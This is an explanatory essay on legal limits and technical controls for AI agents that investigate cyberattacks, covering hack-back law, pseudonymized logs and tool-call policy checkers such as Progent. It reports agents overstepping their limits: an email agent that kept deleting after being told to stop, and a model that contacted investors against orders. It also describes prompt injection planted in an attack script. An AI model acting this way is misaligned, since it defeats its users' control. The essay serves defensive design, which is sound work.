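The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the second prohibition covers entering files or areas that are off limits, but not misusing information one is allowed to see. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that collecting pages open to everyone probably doesn't violate the CFAA. LinkedIn later won because hiQ had broken its user agreement. An agent that reads public profiles is therefore unlikely to be committing a crime under the CFAA, though it may be breaking the site's terms.

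If the attack script contains a working login for a server or mailbox, the agent is not allowed to use it to see who owns the account. Finding a login doesn't give anyone permission to use it, and opening someone's stored email this way can also violate the Stored Communications Act (SCA). These limits apply even though the attacker broke the law first, and the account may belong to another victim.

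Defamation law applies once a company tells others what its agent concluded. A private person who sues generally has to prove that the company made a false statement of fact about them to someone else and was at least careless about whether it was true. In many states the law presumes harm when the statement accuses someone of a crime. Good-faith reports to the police usually have some legal protection, which is another reason to go to the police rather than the public.

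Calling the conclusion a "hypothesis" helps the company, but not much if readers would assume it rests on undisclosed facts. The agent's records could also hurt the company. If the company published a report like the first one in the Cline case, the accused person's lawyer could point out that an automated checker had twice rejected the accusation.

State laws add further duties, which vary by state. California's main privacy act largely excludes publicly available information, but the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company's inferences about a person can be personal information even if they come from public sources. A conclusion that someone is probably the attacker is such an inference. Some states, including Illinois, let people sue over doxing, generally when the publisher intended harm or recklessly ignored the risk. Many states also license private investigators.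 A company investigating an attack on itself usually doesn't need a license, but a vendor paid to identify people for its customers might.

### The Justice Department's advice on gathering intelligence

In 2020 the Justice Department's Cybersecurity Unit published *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data from Illicit Sources*. This advice doesn't bind courts, but it shows how federal prosecutors view the work of defenders who visit criminal forums.

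Defenders face little legal risk in reading posts on a forum if they got in legitimately, but entering with stolen credentials or through a security flaw can break the law. They may use an invented identity, but they shouldn't pose as a real person without that person's permission. Taking part in the forum is riskier, because asking questions can look like soliciting a crime, and giving criminals useful information or tools to win their trust can amount to aiding their crimes.

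The department also says that companies are unlikely to be prosecuted for buying back their own stolen data, although paying is illegal if the seller is under sanctions. If the purchase includes other people's data, the department advises the buyer to set it aside without reading it and inform the police or the owners. The same advice would have suited the copied databases in the OALABS case.

The recommendations include written rules of engagement that a lawyer has reviewed, records of what the defenders did and why, and an existing relationship with the FBI. These precautions also protect the defenders, because police watching a forum may mistake an undercover analyst for a criminal.

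The department wrote this guidance for human analysts, and some of it is harder to apply to agents. An agent instructed to obtain information might offer a password list to gain a forum's trust because members asked for one, which an analyst would know is a bad idea. The simplest precaution is to give the agent read-only access to forums.

### What the company must remove before sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private organizations voluntarily share threat information with the government and each other (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). The act protects organizations that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing.

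Under one of those rules, a company must check an indicator of compromise before sharing it, and remove anything not directly related to the threat that it knows to be personal information about a specific individual or to identify one. It can instead use software that does this automatically. Government guidance from 2016 gives the example of a phishing email, where the sender's address and the malicious link are directly related to the threat, but the recipients' names and addresses usually aren't.

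This duty protects victims better than suspects. The company would have to remove its customers' email addresses from the login records, but it could argue that the username in the script is directly related to the attack. The word "knows" weakens the duty further, because a company can share a bystander's details if it doesn't realize whose they are. The act describes indicators mostly in technical terms. This wording suggests that a name an agent guessed from a web search may not qualify as one, and that a company sharing it might not be protected from a lawsuit.

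The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force as of early December 2026, but only until 11 December. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* reports that Congress revived it that November and extended it again to September 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a stopgap then extended it into December, and that industry groups want the act's liability protections to last until 2035.

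Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. If the act lapses again, companies could still share threat information where other laws allow it, but the act would no longer protect new sharing or require companies to remove personal information. A company's agent should keep removing that information anyway, so that the company doesn't have to rewrite the agent's filters each time the act lapses.

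### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft's action against a group it called Storm-2139 shows how a company can combine a John Doe lawsuit with its own investigation. In December 2024, the company sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used customers' exposed login credentials to get into its AI services, bypassed the safeguards and resold access. Buyers used the service to make harmful material, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft alleged that three of the ten ran the service and seven used it.

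The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, which disrupted the group and gave Microsoft more evidence about who was behind it. When the filings became public in January 2025, members began speculating about the John Does' identities in channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. Others posted the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs online.

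On 27 February Microsoft announced an amended complaint in a post titled *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. The company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it aimed to stop them, dismantle the operation and deter others. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police. It also didn't name the celebrities, and it kept the images and prompts out of its court filings so that they wouldn't spread further.

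Microsoft handled much of this carefully. It went to court before it named anyone, a judge approved the seizure, and the people it accused could in principle answer the complaint. It also had records from the services they had allegedly abused. Few victims of a password attack would have such records.

Still, the lawsuit didn't require Microsoft to publish the four names in a blog post. No court had yet found any of the four responsible, and defendants abroad may never appear in Virginia to contest the claim, in which case Microsoft can win by default without anyone testing its evidence. Microsoft didn't explain in the announcement how it had linked each alias to a real name. Emails from suspects who blamed one another would be poor evidence without corroboration.

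Microsoft withheld the two Americans' names to protect an investigation, and did not suggest it was less sure of them. The two Americans were probably also the easiest to arrest. Publicity may have seemed more useful against people American police couldn't easily reach, but those people are also the least able to clear their names in an American court.

### The case for letting companies strike back

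Companies have decent reasons for wanting to do more than sue. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States over $20 billion a year. Large technology companies own much of the infrastructure that criminals use, and some have intelligence comparable to a state's. They often see an attack before the police do, and the attackers are often in countries that won't arrest them.

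The OALABS case illustrates how a rule that protects an attacker's server from everyone but the police can leave victims unwarned. The owner of the hijacked server could lawfully copy the files that revealed the other breaches because they were on the owner's machine. If the intruder had rented a server instead, the same files might have been accessible with a single login, but opening them could have been a crime.

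Some members of Congress introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress never passed it. The bill would have given victims of cyberattacks a defence against prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first and could not have destroyed other people's data, and anyone harmed could still have sued them. But the bill would also have allowed some reconnaissance on intermediary computers, which often belong to other victims.

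Others have suggested reviving letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships attack a country's enemies.

### The August 2026 memorandum

The Trump administration took up part of the idea this year. In its March strategy, it promised to "unleash the private sector", but the national cyber director later said this didn't mean companies would run offensive campaigns, CyberScoop reported. On 12 August, President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which sets up a program for companies to run such campaigns under government control.

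The program will let vetted American companies break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to spy on or disrupt them. One director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. The departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that finds it has accidentally targeted an American, or a computer in the United States, must stop, limit its use of the data and report the mistake.

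A company that hacks back by entering an attacker's server on its own initiative is as exposed to prosecution as it was before the presidential memorandum. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department unit that wrote the 2020 guidance, says the memorandum creates no new powers and can't override the CFAA. The CFAA already exempts lawfully authorized "investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum describes the program's operations in almost the same words, apparently to bring the participating companies under that exemption.

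### Error, escalation and accountability

The program needs only group-level attribution, since an operation targets a criminal organization and not necessarily a named person. This is easier than identifying an individual. The memorandum also lowers the standard of proof on one important point by assuming that a foreign group isn't part of a government, or wholly run by one, unless "clear intelligence" shows that it is. A lack of evidence therefore counts in favour of going ahead, much as the failed searches in the Cline case counted against the researcher.

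Another panelist at the institute's event called it "farcical" to think private companies would be better at attribution than the National Security Agency. The panelist is probably right about foreign groups in general, though a company may well know more about an attack on its own network. Written approval of each operation should catch some mistakes if the officials have time to check the company's evidence themselves.

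A mistake about who runs a group could bring retaliation from a state. CSIS says some criminal groups in Russia have close links with the government, and that working out those links could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. The memorandum excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a government or wholly under its direction, so the program could target a gang that works for a government part of the time. CSIS reads the exclusion more broadly, as forbidding operations against groups associated with a state.

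Accountability is the weakest part of the design. Before the memorandum appeared, Deibert (2026) warned in *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* that contractors, unlike military commanders, have no duty to notify Congress, and that they may invoke commercial secrecy when lawmakers ask questions. The memorandum gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Its rule about accidental targets covers Americans and computers in the United States, but not a family in Brazil whose streaming box relays a criminal's traffic. A company can forfeit its bond, but the memorandum doesn't provide for paying that money to anyone the company harmed. Aspen Digital compares the bond to those that governments once required from privateers, and rejects the administration's claim that the companies are ordinary contractors.

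The companies may not want the job. They get legal protection only while they follow the government's instructions exactly, and that protection doesn't apply in foreign courts, so Bailey thinks they are "buying a lot of risk without much protection". In a later article, *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (Bailey, 2026), he predicts that executives of companies large enough to matter are unlikely to accept such ill-defined risks. The operating procedures were due in October, but in the middle of that month the government was still choosing the program's leaders and hadn't settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026).

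AI agents make it harder to manage errors and accountability. The memorandum encourages automation where appropriate, but Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that agents in offensive operations are more likely to exceed the approved limits and could cost a company its bond "at machine speed". Officials who approve an operation in writing can't foresee every system an agent will decide to enter.

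Courts already offer a slower way to disrupt attackers. Microsoft seized Storm-2139's website with a judge's permission. In 2011 the government used court orders to take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cites Coreflood as an early example of government and industry working together. In both cases, a judge outside the investigation reviewed the evidence before the seizure.

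The program could affect the company in the password attack even if it never joins. Participating companies may collect threat information from other businesses and use it to propose operations. If the company gives them its agent's whole case file, a name that the agent guessed from a username could end up in a proposal for government-backed hacking. The company should send the logs and the script, but not the guessed name.

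## Logs that hide names until enough evidence accumulates

A company can tell its agent to leave names out of its reports, but the agent will still read them in the logs. In 1997 Sobirey, Fischer-Hübner and Rannenberg addressed a similar problem in intrusion detection, the automatic search of logs for signs of an attack. They proposed giving the detection software pseudonyms instead of usernames, and restoring a name only when there was good reason to suspect its owner.

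Whoever holds the key for turning pseudonyms back into names can look up anybody. Biskup and Flegel's *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection* (2000) proposed building a limit into the system, so that a name can be recovered from the logs only once suspicion passes a set threshold.

In *Technischer Datenschutz für IDS und FDS durch Pseudonymisierung*, Flegel, Raabe and Wacker (2009) describe a version for employees' computers with two ways to unlock a name. If the company knows the steps of an attack in advance, each step a user carries out releases one piece of the key. For suspicious behaviour that fits no known pattern, the company gives the pieces to several people, who have to cooperate to unlock the name.

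### Splitting the key

Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key in 1979. It turns a secret into shares, any t of which recover the secret, while t − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. The secret s is the constant term of a polynomial of degree t − 1 whose other coefficients are random:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here p is prime, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p. These remainders form a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work. Each share is one point on the curve, and the secret is the curve's value at zero. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1.

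Take a secret of 5, a threshold of three shares and p = 17:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² (mod 17)

At x = 1 the value is 10. At x = 2 it is 19, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17, and at x = 3 it is 32, which leaves 15. The shares are therefore (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 15).

To recover the secret, the holders multiply each share's value by a weight and add the results. The weight of share i is the product of xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) over all the other shares j. For the first share this is 2/1 × 3/2 = 3, and the other two weights are −3 and 1. So:

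f(0) = 3·10 − 3·2 + 1·15 = 39 = 5 (mod 17)

Someone with only the first two shares knows that the secret is 3·10 − 3·2 + y, or 24 + y, modulo 17, where y is the missing third value. If y is 0 the secret is 7, if y is 1 it is 8, and so on through all 17 possibilities. For each possible secret, exactly one choice of the random coefficients fits the two known shares, so the shares don't make any secret more likely than it was before, no matter how much computing power the person has.

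Splitting an encryption key is safer than splitting the identity directly. If the company split staff number 5 and one holder submitted 14 instead of 15, the calculation would give 4, which is somebody else's staff number. A wrong key would normally produce gibberish instead. The key also has to be very long, because if there were only 17 possible keys, anyone could try them all on an encrypted name.

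### What the agent sees and asks for

Suppose the script in the password attack came from a staff account. The agent's logs show that "K41" uploaded it at two in the morning from an unfamiliar device. K41 stands for the same account in every log, so the agent can still connect the account's logins, files and devices.

Hashing a username, which means calculating a short fingerprint from it, is not a safe way to create these codes. Zimmer, Burkert and colleagues (2019) point out in *PEEPLL* that there are few enough possible email or IP addresses for someone to hash them all and compare the results. An agent that can run programs could do this with a staff list almost instantly. Their system uses random codes instead. Programs near each log source hash the identifier together with a secret key, and a separate vault matches the result to a code. The vault doesn't have the key, so it can't work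 out whose code it is storing.

The agent can contain the threat by suspending K41 without learning a name. The login server already has the identity of anyone trying to log in, so it can look up that person's code and refuse K41. The same system could pass on messages, for example to ask K41's owner whether the login was theirs, or to warn customers whose passwords worked.

Next, the agent requests disclosure, giving the code, the suspicious events, the reason someone needs the name and any innocent explanation, such as a stolen password. The company might give shares to the security manager, the data protection officer and a member of the works council, which represents employees, and require any two of them to agree. They could reasonably refuse if the suspension has already stopped the attack and nobody plans to speak to the employee.

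If they agree, they should reveal one name only. With Shamir's method alone, whoever reassembles the key could keep it and decrypt every other name encrypted with it. Petersen (2018) avoids this by combining the method with ElGamal encryption. The public key is h = gˢ, where g is a public number and s is the shared secret. To encrypt a name m, the system picks a random number r and stores two values:

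gʳ and m × hʳ

Each holder raises gʳ to the power of their own share. Raising each result to its interpolation weight and multiplying them together gives gʳˢ, which equals hʳ. Dividing the second stored value by hʳ leaves the name. Nobody reassembles s in the process, so revealing the next name requires a new request.

The people who approve a disclosure don't have to learn the name either. *Revocable anonymity* describes a scheme for anonymous internet services in which only the law enforcement agency learns the user's name. A company could send the name to the agent, or preferably just to the manager who will speak to the employee. The name identifies the account's owner, who may not be the person who was using it.

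### Where to set the threshold

Flegel and colleagues let some names unlock automatically because the people holding shares have limited time. If those people had to decide every case, the company would have to set the threshold for disclosure too high, which would weaken security.

Automatic disclosure has a serious weakness, though, because it can identify a victim. If an intruder steals an employee's password and completes the attack pattern, the system will reveal the employee's name, which a careless reader could easily mistake for the attacker's.

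If the system only counts suspicious events, ordinary false alarms can also lead it to name innocent people. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, and each sets off one false alarm a month on average, at random. With a threshold of three events, the system would name about 80 innocent people a month. A threshold of five would cut this to about four a month, and seven to about one a year. But with a threshold of seven, an intruder who needs only six suspicious steps would stay hidden.

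This gets worse over time, and if the shares never expired, over 99% of these employees would reach five events within a year. The company therefore has to replace the codes and restart the count at intervals. Petersen's design changes pseudonyms according to time and use, and Zimmer and colleagues also limit how far records can be linked, because a profile attached to one code gets more revealing as it grows. However, a patient attacker can wait for a new code, and an investigator may be unable to connect events recorded under different codes. Real false alarms also aren't spread evenly across employees. System administrators' routine work often looks like an attack, so they would probably be the first people the system named.

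The main difficulty for people holding shares is being available. The Hugging Face intruder did much of its work on a Saturday, when two approvers might be hard to reach. The agent can suspend an account without them, but it may need a name urgently if, for example, someone inside the building seems to be copying files. The company could let the on-call manager reveal a single name alone, with an immediate notice to the other holders and a written explanation the next day. This gives one person the power the design was meant to take away, so the company should limit how often anyone can use it.

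Flegel and colleagues also concede that administrators with the highest privileges can read the keys from the memory of the computer that creates the pseudonyms, and that no available technique prevents this. They considered the risk manageable because so few people have those privileges. A defensive agent may well have them, since it needs broad access to investigate and contain attacks. It must not have them on that computer, or it could read the names before enough evidence accumulates. An intruder who gains the same privileges can read the names as well.

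### German law and current products

Much of this research comes from Germany, where Flegel and colleagues argued that pseudonyms could make otherwise unlawful monitoring lawful. As they read German law in 2009, a company could not continuously screen every employee's readable records for the first signs of fraud, but it could screen pseudonymized records and reveal a name once there was concrete suspicion. They wanted the works council and the data protection officer to help write the detection rules, so that a match would be real grounds for suspicion.

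Polenz (2025), in *Protokollierung*, lists a federal rule, no longer in force, under which data stored purely for security could be used only for that purpose. A state law in Schleswig-Holstein still forbids using employees' security data to check their conduct or performance. Elsewhere, a company and its works council can put the same restriction into a workplace agreement, along with the names of the people who hold shares and the grounds for using them.

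The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill the German government sent to parliament in June, would set similar rules for federal networks. The BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, would have to pseudonymize stored log data wherever software can do so automatically, and could keep the data for at most 18 months. Restoring a name for manual work would require an order from the agency's president or a delegated official qualified to serve as a judge, and the agency would have to document the decision. Polenz describes similar provisions in earlier versions of the law.

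This is a good approval rule, but it relies on one official instead of a split key. Most of its restrictions apply to manual processing, apparently on the assumption that people reading logs threaten privacy more than software analysing them does. That was reasonable when the software only matched patterns, but an AI agent's analysis is also automated, and the agent can interpret log entries and link them to a person.

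Some companies sell reversible pseudonyms. DTEX (2023) offers them in a product for detecting employees who put data at risk, and stresses that customers must store the identities separately. ITSMX advertises disclosure that requires two people's approval, with a record of each request and a process for involving the works council. These are sales claims. ITSMX describes its protection as a layer between the database and the screen, which suggests that someone with direct access to the database could bypass it. Menges, Latzo and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards GDPR-compliant data processing in modern SIEM systems* that existing security monitoring systems often handle personal data without regard to data protection principles, so logs that hide names were not standard practice.

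Logs are harder to prepare for a language model than for the older detection software. That software mostly needed fixed fields such as a user ID, which a program can replace reliably. A language model also reads email subjects, chat messages and file paths, and many computers put the username in the path of every personal file. Another program has to find and replace every name in this text before the model sees the log, and one miss can reveal who K41 is. Even with every name removed, the remaining details may identify someone, as the experiments with anonymized interviews showed.

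The agent's other tools can also undo the coding. Köcher (2025), in *Pseudonym oder anonym*, explains that data can identify someone indirectly if the additional information needed is realistically available. For a defensive agent, that depends on which other records it can open. If it can open the staff rota, a single lookup may show who was working at two in the morning.

### People whose names the company doesn't have

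Sealed logs protect employees and customers, because the company already holds their names and can encrypt them. They do very little for the outsider in the original password attack, because the company has only that person's IP address and perhaps a username, with no name to seal. The company could replace the IP address with a code in the agent's logs and let the firewall keep the real one, but the agent would still find any username in the script. If the agent has open web access, it can search for that username, so the search tool needs its own limits.

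The OALABS case falls in between, because the attacker was an outsider whose résumé was already in the captured files. A program could have encrypted the résumé before any AI tool read the sessions and split the key between the lead investigator and a lawyer, who would both have had to agree before it went to the police. The program would have had to encrypt the whole résumé, since his education and location could identify him without his name. It might still have missed the session in which he confirmed his home IP address to the agent, because an IP address doesn't look unusual in a hacker's logs.

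## Writing the limits as rules that software enforces

A company can keep its agent from searching the web for the username in the attack script by choosing a model trained to respect privacy, telling the agent not to search, or putting software between the agent and the search tool. Training helps in situations that nobody at the company foresaw, and an instruction takes a minute to write. An agent can disregard both, but the software can block the search even if the agent attempts it.

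### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, and released a new edition on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the previous edition and finds more emphasis, among the rules that no customer can override, on not exposing private personal information. The new edition also says models should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that models should respect contextual integrity, so something a user mentioned in private shouldn't turn up in an email to colleagues. Models should also check before taking costly or unclear actions. For example, if the bank details have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying.

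An earlier edition, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), explicitly requires models to refuse to reveal someone's private or sensitive details, even if those details are already on the web. Models also must not act as enforcers of laws or morality. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 edition similar in practice to the one it replaced, so these rules probably still hold in some form. But whether information is private depends partly on context, and the examples involve a mayor's phone number and the home addresses of a company's staff, so a defensive agent has to work out for itself whether the name behind an attacker's username is private.

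Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values that Claude should weigh against others. It is firmer about unilateral action, stating that Claude should for now practically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because its judgment isn't good enough yet and mistakes could do serious harm. Claude can still object or decline to continue. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own.

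Both companies also bind customers to usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits compiling or monitoring people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibits tracking someone's location or communications without consent. Neither policy clearly forbids searching for a username, because a company could argue that it had read only public pages.

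Models also don't always follow the published principles. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 contacted investors after its user told it to stop.

### How an agent loses an instruction

In February 2026 a director of alignment at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but to wait for approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and continued after the director told it to stop. A defensive agent reading thousands of log entries could lose an instruction in the same way.

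SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate depends on the tasks, so it could be much higher or lower for a defensive agent. As *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) explains, the underlying problem is that the control is in the same place as the thing it controls. The model receives the rule along with the rest of its input, and the same model determines whether the rule is followed.

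Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that knows the limits will propose fewer forbidden steps. They just shouldn't be the only protection.

### Checking each tool call

An agent acts on the outside world through tool calls, which are requests to run a search, send a message or change a firewall setting. Each call has a tool name and arguments, such as the search terms, so ordinary software can check it before it runs.

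*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such checks. A rule has a trigger, one or more conditions, and an action to take if the conditions hold. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, and the software prompts the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a substitute action or make the model reconsider.

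The team wrote rules for 25 categories of risky code and gave an agent 30 risky instructions in each. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. The rules flagged about 91% when the team excluded two categories in which the code did not contain the requested flaw. The team inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them, about one in six, through as harmless.

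The team wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks that it then tested, so the result doesn't show how well the rules handle risks the team didn't anticipate. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code in cases the model hadn't seen, but only 71% of the hazards for an agent controlling a robot arm. Hand-written rules stopped all the hazardous tasks in the robot test, but the agent's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

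AgentSpec lets a call through if no rule applies to it, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that no rule allows. Progent's default suits identity lookups much better, because nobody can list all the ways to look someone up.

In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's task, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, then compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

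A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval if the new policy would allow anything that the old one blocked. The solver that checks this isn't a language model, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it classify a wider policy as a narrower one.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions to hijack agents handling email, banking and travel. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. In the main tests, the team imitated a careless user by approving all of those automatically, so the protection didn't depend on anyone reading the requests.

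*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on policies that people can easily get wrong, and that Progent checks tool calls but not the text an agent writes. It adds that malicious tool results could loosen the policy during an update. The approval step protects against this only if the approver sometimes refuses.

AirGapAgent, a Google design from 2024, limits the data an agent receives. One model reads the user's data and the task, and selects only the data that the task requires. A second model, which talks to outsiders, receives only that selection. In Google's tests, an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94% of private data, but a single manipulative message reduced that to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. If a company built its defensive agent this way, the part with web access would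 never receive the username and so couldn't search for it.

Google's later system CaMeL (2025) also tracks where each piece of data came from, so a rule could treat a username from the attacker's script differently from one that an analyst typed. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. Commercial agents have begun to include broadly similar checks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users set and a separate check before the company's always-on agents act.

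### One search, from proposal to refusal

Suppose the agent responding to the password attack proposes a web search for the username from the script. The checking software first parses the call, splitting it into the tool's name and its arguments. It then compares the search terms with a list of identifiers from the incident and finds that the username is on the list.

It then looks for rules about that tool. Progent applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, so a general permission to search can't override a specific ban. Written roughly in Progent's notation, the relevant rule might be:

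```
forbid web_search when { query contains an identifier from this incident },
fallback return "Use the listed security sources. Report the operator as unknown."
```

The rule matches, so the software blocks the search and sends the agent the message instead. This works better here than AgentSpec's "stop", which would end the whole task while the attack was still going on. The agent can then propose a search of a listed security source, which another rule allows. If it proposes something that no rule mentions, the software blocks that too.

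For a report to the police, the fallback would be to ask the security manager. The software holds the message, shows the manager its exact text, and sends it only if the manager agrees.

### A policy for the password attack

The policy below is an illustration, and a real one would need legal review and testing. It covers only the password attack on the login page and expires after 72 hours unless a person renews it. OpenAI's October 2025 edition also calls for a time limit on every grant of autonomy, after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new one.

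| Field | Block the address | Check it against threat lists | Search the username | Name a suspect | Notify the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Password attack | Password attack | Password attack | Password attack | Password attack |
| Purpose | Stop the login attempts | See whether other defenders reported it | Find related attacks | None for the agent | Report the attack |
| Type of identifier | IP address | IP address | Username | A person's name | IP address, times and script |
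| Permitted sources | Login records | Downloaded threat lists | Listed security sources only | None | Incident file |
| Evidence required | 100 failed logins in an hour | Address is in the login records | Username is in the script | Evidence that an imitator couldn't have produced | A confirmed break-in |
| Approver | None | None | None | Security manager and lawyer, without the agent | Security manager |
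| Recipients | Firewall | Security team | Security team | Police | Police |
| Deletion date | Block ends after one hour | 30 days | 30 days, or at once if irrelevant | Lawyer sets it | When the case ends, with a yearly review |
| **Agent's call** | **Allow** | **Allow** | **Allow there, deny elsewhere** | **Deny** | **Ask** |

The agent checks the address against downloaded threat lists so that it doesn't have to send the address to an outside service. A match would link the address to other attacks but not to a culprit. The agent blocks the address only from the login page, in case other customers share it.

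The agent can never name a suspect, even with evidence as strong as the résumé in the OALABS case. The manager and the lawyer decide what to do with such a file. The police report goes out without a suspect's name unless they add one.

Software can check some of these fields much better than others. It can compare an identifier with the incident file, a source with a list, and today's date with a deletion date. It can count the failed logins itself. It can't verify the purpose of a search, and an agent could enter "find related attacks" for almost any search. It also can't judge whether an imitator could have produced a piece of evidence, so a person must. The agent shouldn't be able to satisfy a condition just by stating that it holds.

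### Searches that don't look like lookups

The rule against searching for the username catches only searches that contain it. In the Hacker News experiment by Lermen and colleagues, the agent identified most people from descriptions of their work, location and interests. A defensive agent could identify the attacker from their writing style, time zone and choice of tools, and each query would look like ordinary research.

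The safer rule is to block all open web search while the agent has access to the incident's files. The drawback is that the agent can't look up an unfamiliar error message or a vulnerability disclosed yesterday. A separate agent that has never seen the files could do those searches, as in AirGapAgent's design. The main agent would send it only software names, version numbers and vulnerability numbers, since a free-text question could include a description of the attacker.

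An agent may also recognize an author from memory, as Desai and colleagues showed, and would then put the name in its report without doing a lookup that software could block. The company could make the report a form with fields for addresses, accounts and times but none for a person's name. But most reports also need a free-text summary, which another program would have to check for names, and it would sometimes miss them.

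### Harmless steps that add up

An agent can narrow an attacker's identity to a few people even if no single query looks like an attempt to identify anyone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it learns from permitted sources that the attacker lives in a city of a million people, has a job held by one resident in 500, and belongs to a club that one resident in 400 has joined. If the traits are independent, only about five people fit all three (1,000,000 ÷ 500 ÷ 400).

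AgentSpec's conditions can depend on the agent's earlier actions, so a rule could count the personal facts collected about one username and stop the agent at, say, two. The count has to cover the whole incident, because otherwise one sub-agent could find the person's city and another their job without either reaching the limit. OpenAI's October 2025 edition requires sub-agents to work under the same limits as the agent that started them, but software should enforce this too.

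Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, proposes that an agent should need new authorization from outside whenever its task changes materially. Going from "what else did this script attack?" to "who wrote it?" is such a change. It is hard for software to detect because the agent may describe both tasks as investigating the attack. A change in the type of identifier is probably the easiest sign to detect. The software could require new approval when an investigation of an address starts producing facts about a person.

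### Text written by the attacker

The attack script could contain a comment telling any AI agent that reads it to look up a particular developer. If the agent obeyed, the software would block the search because the policy doesn't allow it. Progent handled this kind of attack well in its tests.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. An attacker who planted an innocent programmer's username in the script could get the agent to search the listed security sources for it, and the rules would allow it. The policy limits the damage by sending the results only to the security team and keeping the programmer's real name out of them. An attacker could also get an important customer blocked by routing failed logins through the customer's office connection. Losing access for an hour would inconvenience the customer, but the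 block would be easy to reverse.

### Approvers who stop reading

A human approver can catch mistakes that no rule anticipated, but only by reading the requests. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study in which Chrome users clicked past 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections. Firefox users in the same study clicked past only about a third of theirs, so the design of a warning probably matters a great deal.

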